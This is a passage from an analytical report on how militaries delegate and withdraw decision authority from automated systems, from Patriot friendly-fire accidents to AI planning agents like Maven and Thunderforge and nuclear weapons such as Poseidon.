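*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there was little else to mistake for a missile and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace. When the army fielded it in 1984, crews were officially instructed not to use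 the automatic mode.

Crews used the automatic mode anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to handle each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the army came home confident. It then cut crew training and let experience levels fall. Hawley warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the army didn't act on the warning.

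### The British Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when the software of a Patriot air-defence battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, reports that the battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

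Several things had gone wrong before the crew looked at the screen. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could query one encrypted code but lacked the settings for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that here refers to the crew's isolation from headquarters rather than to decisions made by a machine.

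The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may start from different moments. The difference matters because a minute is long enough to ask other units what they can see. The inquiry thought if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

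The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the battery was in, but it describes people making the decision and launching the missile, so by its account a human was in the loop. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's crew approved the launch.

The next day an American F-16 pilot fired a radar-homing missile at a Patriot battery south of Najaf, knocking out its radar but not hurting the crew. The Defense Science Board (2005) explains that the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. The missile steered itself to the radar, but a person had decided to attack, so the military had no delegated decision to take back.

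### A fighter shot down under the new safeguard

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. The radar and software could still track and classify targets, but a battery could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Crews also had to approve any shot at an anti-radiation missile, but batteries could stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

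On 2 April a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference between radars had probably produced the false track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as someone made it ready. The interceptors' own radars searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

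The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley describes the error slightly differently, saying that the jet happened to be near the false track and that the crew may never have known they had fired at an aircraft. Neither account gives how many seconds the crew had.

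In both versions, people in several places accepted what the software showed them. Adding more people to the decision helps little if they all rely on the same track.

The standby order shows how a partial withdrawal of authority can fail. It returned a decision to humans but tied it to the launcher switch, which had previously meant only "get ready". While the software was in automatic mode, using that switch fired the interceptors. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought that unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

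### The Air Force takes over

The US Air Force had operational control of the Patriot units. After the second loss, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. Within two weeks of the first accident, commanders had withdrawn almost all of the machine's authority.

The new rule also moved authority from the army's crews up the human chain of command. Hawley considers it impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often no time to ask permission, and says it in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so nobody found out how much harm the delay would have done.

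### What the inquiries recommended

The British inquiry blamed no single cause. Its published recommendations mostly concern identification equipment and airspace coordination, although it criticised Patriot's classification criteria, rules and training. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence.

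The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success over the whole campaign. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. The board named three shortfalls: the identification equipment performed very poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's "largely automatic" operation was poorly suited to the conditions.

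Patriot's software was designed for a heavy missile attack, but it was operating in a sky full of friendly aircraft. By the board's figures, Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. Those two mistakes still made up 18 percent of the 11 American engagements, because there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements.

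The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley quotes the board's full report as calling for a move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy.

### Did automatic fire return?

The Patriot system kept its automatic mode. Commanders left it switched on under the standby order, and the later restriction applied to permission to fire without changing what the software could do. In January 2017, nearly 14 years after the accidents, Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot. It is not clear from public accounts whether crews have since regained permission to fire automatically.

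Human control did not improve as much as the formal rules suggest. The army added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But in a later test of revised software, conditions like those of 2003 were still common, and crews again committed simulated fratricides. In Hawley's view, training remained too short, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of its rules.

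The earlier ban is the best evidence that militaries can take authority back from machines. It lasted from 1984 until 1991, when Scuds, a faster threat, made human approval too slow. The software's ability to handle unusual cases had changed little. In the delegation game, the advantage *a* rose while the accident cost *c* stayed about the same.

The 2003 restriction lasted longer, but for much of that time Patriot crews faced no large missile attack. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. A government could therefore restore automatic fire for good reasons without fixing the problems that led it to take that authority away.

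An accident can also push a military to keep or extend a machine's authority. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a timing error had built up because the computer had run too long without a restart. Engineers already had a fix but had not treated it as urgent. When a system fails to fire, the natural response is to repair the software, and perhaps to let it act sooner.

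### Captains who made the decision

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a computerised system that tracks aircraft and directs missiles. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the case, although it was the captain who decided to fire. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

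The machine was to blame only in the broader sense that its design served the crew poorly. Ding argues that the navy's way of buying software gave sailors too little say in its design and made them likely to fail. The large displays did not show altitude, and a smaller screen gave it only as a number, so a sailor had to compare several readings to tell whether an aircraft was rising or falling. This was a serious fault, but a better display would have fixed it. The machine had never had authority over the decision, so the navy had none to take back. It went on to study how crews make decisions under stress.

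In a similar case on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against Houthi drones and missiles when it fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, from the official investigation, that the crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two aviators ejected before the ship's missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

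Equipment failures made the mistake more likely. The identification system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The link that shared the positions of friendly aircraft was also unreliable. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible for a decision that was "neither responsible nor prudent".

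The navy relieved the captain in January 2025. The identification fault affected other ships too, and the navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. None of these measures reduces what Aegis may do by itself. If anything, better software and data could make officers more willing to rely on it.

### Accidents with no decision to take back

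In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla. Official investigators blamed a mechanical fault, but early press reports had suggested that the gun's computer failed, and the accident became a popular example of a robot weapon running amok. If the investigators were right, no software chose the soldiers as targets, and the sensible response was to repair the gun. The accident is poor evidence about delegating authority to machines.

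The US Navy's drone boats had software faults. In a 2025 collision off California, one boat stalled and another ran into it, after which the Pentagon paused a supplier's contract. In an earlier accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The drone boats were allowed to steer themselves, but the tests did not involve permission to attack anything.

Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran has so far provided no clear example of machine error either. On the night of 1–2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command at first attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the incident to the dangers of military AI.

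Later reports suggest that a human pilot shot down the American jets. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at them. The pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones that had entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. If these reports are right, the drone incursion contributed to the mistake, but no autonomous weapon chose the targets.

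On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. The military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Again, no air-defence battery was involved. Abraham (2026) counts at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire since the war began, in *Iran war*. People can clearly make this mistake without software, which gives some support to those who hope machines would make it less often.

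### A Ukrainian soldier labelled as Russian

Ukrainian developers and soldiers have kept a person in the process partly because of an error by recognition software. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that the software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody was hurt, but those who saw the error concluded they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. The software could suggest what it had found, but a person would still confirm the attack.

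Bondar described this as more a safety measure than an ethical one. Ukraine had no law limiting military AI, and all the branches she spoke to said they did not yet trust the technology. The case is good evidence that armies can learn from a near miss. But people drop a restriction based on error rates once they believe errors have become rare enough. By July 2026, Ukrainian forces were testing software that selects targets independently in occupied Crimea. The people involved may not be the ones who saw the earlier mistake, so this could be a different group's judgment rather than a change of mind.

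### How long did the changes last?

| Case | Authority before | Accident | Authority after | Duration of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, March 2003 | Crew approves the shot | Tornado shot down | Launchers on standby; automatic mode kept for ballistic missiles | About ten days, until the next accident |
| Patriot, April 2003 | Automatic fire once a launcher is ready | F/A-18 shot down | Air Force approves every shot | At least until 2017 |
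| F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | Pilot | Radar hit | No delegated decision to withdraw | None |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Captain | Airliner shot down | Captain | None |
| South African gun, 2007 | Unclear; fault reportedly mechanical | Nine soldiers killed | Unclear | Unknown |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain | One jet shot down, one narrowly missed | Captain | None |
| US drone boats, 2025 | Boats steer themselves | Collision and capsizing | One software contract paused | Unknown |
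| Iran war, 2026 | Pilots, according to early findings | Four American fighters lost | Pilots | None known |
| Ukrainian recognition software | Software suggests, person confirms | Soldier misidentified, nobody hurt | Person still confirms | Still the common view in 2025; independent selection in tests by July 2026 |

The Patriot is the only clear case of a military withdrawing a machine's authority to fire after an accident. It supports the skeptics' prediction that commanders can take authority back, and do so quickly in the middle of a war. It gives less support to the prediction that they will keep that authority from the machine, because the long restriction after 2003 has not, as far as is publicly known, been tested by the kind of missile attack that ended the first ban.

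### Withdrawals leave better records than expansions

Outsiders usually learn when a military takes authority back from a machine, because the accidents that prompt the decision also lead to inquiries, dismissals and news reports. An expansion of the machine's authority is easier to miss, since it may need only a new setting or a line in a unit's orders. The public knows how much the US Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 largely because investigators had to explain the friendly-fire deaths of 2003.

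Suppose that over a decade, 20 units give their weapons more authority and five take some back after accidents. If outsiders hear of every withdrawal but only one expansion in ten, they will count five withdrawals and two expansions. They will conclude that authority is shrinking, although expansions outnumbered withdrawals four to one.

The list of known cases may also undercount restraint, because a crew that never switches on an automatic mode produces no report. The list therefore can't show whether machines have gained or lost authority overall. In *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, Tucker (2026) urges the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to learn from experience. A central record of incidents would help with that, but it would show the overall direction only if it also included changes of mode and permission made when nothing went wrong.

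Militaries also notice some accidents far more easily than others. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado saw the target disappear from their screen and thought they had shot down an enemy missile. People understood what had happened only after the aircraft failed to return. If a drone searching for trucks behind enemy lines hits a civilian van, the side that launched it loses nobody and may receive no video of the strike. An army that learns mainly from its own losses will underestimate how often its weapons choose the wrong target.

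At the level of campaigns, a mistake could be harder still to recognise. If planning software scheduled an attack on the railway a week too early, the army might lose a battle without knowing that a different plan would have won it. There would be no missing pilot or wreckage to investigate, and officers could reasonably blame the enemy or the weather. Commanders might therefore leave authority with such a program for years, even though they took it back from Patriot within days of a visible accident.

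## How much operational planning do AI agents now do?

Software can now help with most steps of planning a campaign, but no military is publicly known to have let it issue a campaign's orders without a person's approval. By that test, it has not reached rung 4 of the ladder of delegated decisions. It is much less clear how closely people examine the plans they approve.

Many of the newer tools are AI agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, searching databases, running other software and using the results to choose what to do next. A chatbot could suggest ways to attack an enemy's fuel supply, while an agent could also look up the depots, try each suggestion in a simulation and draft the orders.

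### What a planning staff does

A planning staff turns a commander's aim into orders. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, use published military doctrine to divide planning into mission analysis, development of courses of action (candidate plans), comparison of those plans, and the commander's choice among them. The staff then write the orders and track the results.

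| Step | In the fuel campaign | What software can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Work out what the general wants, by when, and with how many missiles | Search and summarise intelligence and documents |
| Courses of action | Draft rival plans, such as depots first or railway first | Draft plans within a minute in experiments |
| Comparison | Play each plan against the enemy's likely replies | Build and run simulations |
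| Choice | The general picks a plan | Rank some of the options |
| Orders | Tell each unit what to attack and when | Draft orders, and pass on a strike order that a user gives |
| Tracking | Check whether the enemy's tanks are short of fuel | Combine reports and drone video on one map |

Every step of planning depends on a guess about what the enemy will do. Park and colleagues warn that a staff that misjudges the enemy's likely plan may prepare the wrong plan in response. For example, if an invader has already moved a month's fuel forward, every plan to attack its depots will fail for that reason, so using software to draft fifty such plans in a minute doesn't help.

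Some of this work is slow enough to make automation attractive. The US military plans each day's air sorties over a decades-old 72-hour cycle, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that decision-support software would let it reconsider that timeline. CSET makes a similar case for resupplying artillery with ammunition. Under both proposals, software could do operational-level work while people keep the final judgment.

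### Maven Smart System

Maven has spread faster than any other system of this kind whose user numbers are public. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon research official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). However, the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much authority the system has, because some users may do little more than look at the map.

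CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how users carry out a strike with Maven. Image-recognition programs search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a target, Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen.

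A person therefore approves each strike. The sequence is tactical because it matches one weapon to one target. Palantir's documents also list planning among Maven's functions, and users can build their own assistants on a language model. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used for this, before the company fell out with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data, from factories to the front, to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Stanley was promoting Maven at the time, which makes the admission more credible. It suggests that the data needed to plan a long campaign were still poorly connected, even in a military as well equipped as that of the United States.

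Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. According to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, technologists sat beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, during the Iran war. They built dozens of prototype apps, some of them AI bots. This is close to the partnership of soldiers and technologists that King describes.

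### Thunderforge

Thunderforge comes closer to campaign planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded the project in March 2025 to a team that included Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, says the system is meant to draft operations plans and orders and to play out alternative courses of action in simulated war games. Its first users were the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. People review what the system produces, and no public evidence suggests that its draft orders reach any unit without that review.

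Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%", but the test behind that figure seems to have measured only mission analysis, one part of planning. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of material that Breaking Defense carried, an independent research organisation found that teams using the software finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of teams without it. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the planning time, the saving on the whole process is 9 percent. The summary does not name the organisation or give the number of teams.

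According to the same summary, agents can build a scenario for a military simulation in hours, a job that usually takes specialists weeks of coding. This may matter more, because a staff could then simulate ten plans instead of one. People would have more to judge and a better chance of finding a flaw before the general chooses.

### The Pentagon's 2026 agent projects

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), published an AI strategy with seven priority projects. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

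The Department of War announced the launch of Agent Network in June in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. According to the announcement, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, are partners in the project. The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision.

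If that is accurate, the project has no authority on rungs 2 to 5. The agents still sort through the intelligence and work out which developments deserve a commander's attention, so officers can reject only the options they are shown.

An intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that many Pentagon offices were beginning to use agents and that staff could build their own. The official thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Senior officials may therefore not know what each agent does, though this doesn't mean that any of them can issue orders.

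The same article cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that language models cannot reliably do tasks that need more computation than they perform while writing an answer. This limits what a model can do in a single answer, but it is a weaker objection to agents, because an agent can pass a difficult calculation, such as matching missiles to depots, to ordinary software built for the purpose.

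The US Army has its own planning tool, COA-GPT, which soldiers tried at a large exercise in California in July 2026. Leaders draw on a shared map to show the agents what they want, which can be easier than describing a manoeuvre in words. According to the US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the tool is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. COA-GPT is still a research platform, and its developers have not yet studied how it changes the work of a planning staff.

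Army leaders want "human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. This is not literally possible, because a person can approve a plan in a second but needs longer to understand it.

### Other militaries

Much less public information is available about planning agents outside the United States. Drinkall mentions British trials of language models in training simulations and of software that combines intelligence from several sources. CSIS notes that NATO allies also use Maven. In Ukraine, Delta and two similar systems, Kropyva and GisArta, combine battlefield reports and offer recommendations, but their known uses are mostly finding targets and sharing a picture of the battle.

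Zhang and Li work for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a defence electronics company. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), they had a language model extract data from simulated military operations, check its own work and write an evaluation. Their method would help military staff compare plans, but their research does not show that any Chinese headquarters uses such a tool.

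| System | Users | Main task | Who approves | Known to send orders without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Over 100,000 people, mostly American | Find targets and match weapons to them | The user who orders the strike | No |
| Thunderforge | Staffs at two US commands | Draft and simulate plans | Staff and commander | No |
| Agent Network | Three US commands | Scan intelligence and offer options | Commander | No; the Pentagon rules out autonomous strikes |
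| COA-GPT | US Army researchers and soldiers | Draft plans in exercises | Soldiers in the exercise | No |
| British tools | Forces in trials | Training and intelligence | Not public | No |
| Delta, Kropyva and GisArta | Ukrainian forces | Combine reports and recommend | Ukrainian staff | No |
| Chinese evaluation method | Researchers | Assess simulated operations | No orders involved | No |

### AI plans against human plans

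The best public comparisons of human and machine planning come from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments. In the second experiment, in summer 2025, crews and software matched aircraft and weapons to given targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cites a general who took part as saying that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes.

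Some of the ten were unusable. In one kind of mistake, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy. The Department of War still judged the software to be as accurate as the crews, and calculated that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

The third experiment, in September 2025, set broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy ship. Six companies and an Air Force team brought tools, and American, British and Canadian operators took part. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

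| | Human planners | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Share that was viable and tactically valid | 48 percent | 97 percent for the best tool |

The gap in quality is striking, but the test conditions favoured the AI tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the participants knew air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work under time pressure. Before the test, the company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing in a form its program could read.

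The experiment is good evidence that software can quickly store and combine a lot of unfamiliar information. It is weaker evidence that the software would outperform a trained staff at the staff's normal work, because a real headquarters would have more experienced planners and much messier data.

The tests also covered only the production of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for making a plan that units can carry out. If all the steps took equal time, doing this one instantly would save less than 8 percent of planning time. Ohlund said in January 2026 that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

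For rung 4, the remaining 3 percent of invalid plans would matter. If a month's campaign needed 30 plans like those in the experiment, a headquarters that sent out the best tool's plans unchecked could expect about one invalid plan a month. "Viable" also means only that units could carry out the plan. A viable strike on the railway may still come a week too early, and the experiments did not test judgments about timing like this.

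In a smaller test, greater speed also did not mean greater accuracy. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports that a language model running without an internet connection answered ten questions on military doctrine in 7.1 minutes, while four air force analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The model and one analyst scored eight, and the other three analysts each scored ten.

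A military learns less from a good test result for an AI agent than from one for a missile. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 established testing practices and found that they rest on assumptions that hold less well for agents. For example, an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently a month after testers approved it, even if nobody has changed its code. Two agents can also produce plans that are each sound but conflict with each other, perhaps because both rely on the same tanker aircraft. Richard and colleagues recommend approving agents only for narrow tasks and letting the approval expire unless new evidence supports it.

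### Do future officers follow bad advice?

Human approval protects an army from software errors only when people notice them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

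The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages are based on trials with both right and wrong advice. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model and estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

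Both groups far more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice, the cadets in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These results are evidence against the idea that people simply do what a computer tells them, and they suggest that military training may help. The study can't prove that training caused the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds, although the analysis adjusts for both.

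Campaign plans are much harder to judge than what the cadets saw. They judged one picture at a time and could see the answer if they looked carefully, but nobody can tell by looking at a plan whether it will win a battle in three weeks. The experiment also tested only what people do with bad advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software didn't alert them, as when a staff overlooks the railway because no draft mentions it.

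As planning software improves, staff who have seen many good plans may check later ones less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people follow wrong advice more often when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Approval in large numbers

Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each AI-generated target in Gaza, confirming that it was male before they authorised a strike. According to Alnajar, who takes the numbers from King's book, Israeli targeting had produced at most 100 targets a year before a system called Gospel raised the rate to 100 a day. Another system, Lavender, raised it to 428 a day.

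At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 428 names in under two and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 71 hours of work a day, or nine officers on eight-hour shifts, which an army at war can supply. If the reports are right, somebody decided that 20 seconds was enough, since the number of targets alone did not require such short reviews.

Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, people made the main decision in advance, when they set the threshold. That decision can matter as much as a hurried review. If one in ten of the names above the threshold is wrong, a list of 37,000 people contains 3,700 mistakes, even if every officer follows the rules.

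The rate of American strikes on Iran in 2026 is harder to interpret. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible without it. Stanley gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Those numbers are compatible with careful review if enough people did it. If ten officers were on duty around the clock, each target could have had about 14 minutes of one officer's time on the first day and 42 minutes on an average day. If only one officer was on duty, each target could have had less than a minute and a half on the first day.

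The effect of software on military planning depends largely on what a military does with the time saved. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software does the collecting, the same analysts could examine each target far more thoroughly. But in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If a headquarters uses all the saved time to work faster and cut staff, fewer people remain who might notice a mistake.

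### Does the person who approves still decide?

One reading of this evidence is that commanders still hold the authority to decide. A commander can reject every option, ask for others and be held responsible for the result. Generals have also rarely written their own plans. A general who picks one of three plans drafted by colonels has clearly made the decision, and it is not obvious why this should change if software drafted them.

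The other reading is that whoever writes the options and sets the pace holds much of the authority. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, treats control over the set of available choices as a form of military competition. In the Air Force's second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. If a commander sees only the three that the program ranks highest, the program has removed 99 percent of the options before anyone looked at them.

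The choice of language model can affect which attacks an AI agent proposes. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which models directed countries' actions, and found that LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, and neither had been adapted for military planning, so the results are not a guide to how Maven or Thunderforge would behave. But they suggest that an official who changes suppliers could unintentionally change which attacks a commander gets to consider.

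The comparison with colonels works well for a slow campaign plan, because the general can ask why the plan puts the railway second, but badly for hundreds of fleeting targets a day, when nobody has time to ask. On present evidence, the first reading fits campaign planning better and the second fits high-volume targeting, though that could change if software starts to rewrite the campaign plan every hour.

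Records could show how much of the planning AI does at a particular headquarters. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call for a continuous archive of a system's actions, the sequence of decisions and its operators' inputs. To show how much of the planning was left to the software, the archive would need to record how long people spent on each plan, which options the software discarded, and what people changed in the remaining options before approving them.

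A low rejection rate would not show whether staff are checking the software's plans. A staff that rejects 2 percent of them may be careless, or the plans may be good. Trainers could find out by slipping 50 seriously flawed plans into an exercise. If the staff reject 45 of them, their approval is a real check. If they reject only one, which is the same 2 percent, they are not distinguishing bad plans from good ones, and the software is in effect deciding. No such figures are public for Maven, Thunderforge or Agent Network.

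Investigators would also need to know what the software does when nobody answers. A program that sends out orders covering several days unless somebody objects within ten minutes is on rung 4 with a human on the loop. The general's screen might look almost the same if the program were instead waiting for approval.

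## Could machines control nuclear retaliation or missile defence?

Software's default action when nobody answers matters most in a nuclear war, because the people who should answer may be dead. Machines could take over three separate decisions: launching a nuclear weapon, guiding it after launch (and perhaps calling it off), and intercepting an incoming missile. Of these, only the decision to launch in response to an attack is on rung 5 of the ladder of delegated decisions. A government can keep that decision for people and still leave guidance and interception to software.

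### Poseidon

Poseidon is a 24-metre, nuclear-powered Russian torpedo with a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin revealed it in 2018 as an uncrewed vehicle that could cross the Atlantic or Pacific and strike the American coast. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives Poseidon's reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres, which could make it hard to intercept.

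Russia tested its Poseidon nuclear torpedo on 28 October 2025, according to The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). Putin said that a submarine launched it with a booster engine and that its reactor then ran for "a certain period of time", which he did not specify. Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025) describes the event only as a separation trial of a weapon still in development.

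The submarine Belgorod has carried Poseidon for tests. Khabarovsk, the first of three submarines designed around the weapon, can reportedly carry six. It was due to enter service in 2020, but Russian military blogs reported its first sea trial only in August 2026. At the end of October, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted the head of a naval support group as saying Khabarovsk would soon join the fleet. In July, Putin was still describing finishing Poseidon and putting it on combat duty as a goal, so the weapon was probably not ready for use in late 2026.

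The torpedo's speed is also uncertain because no public test has confirmed it. A 10,000-kilometre journey would take more than eight days at 50 km/h and less than three at 150 km/h, but a faster torpedo needs far more power and makes more noise.

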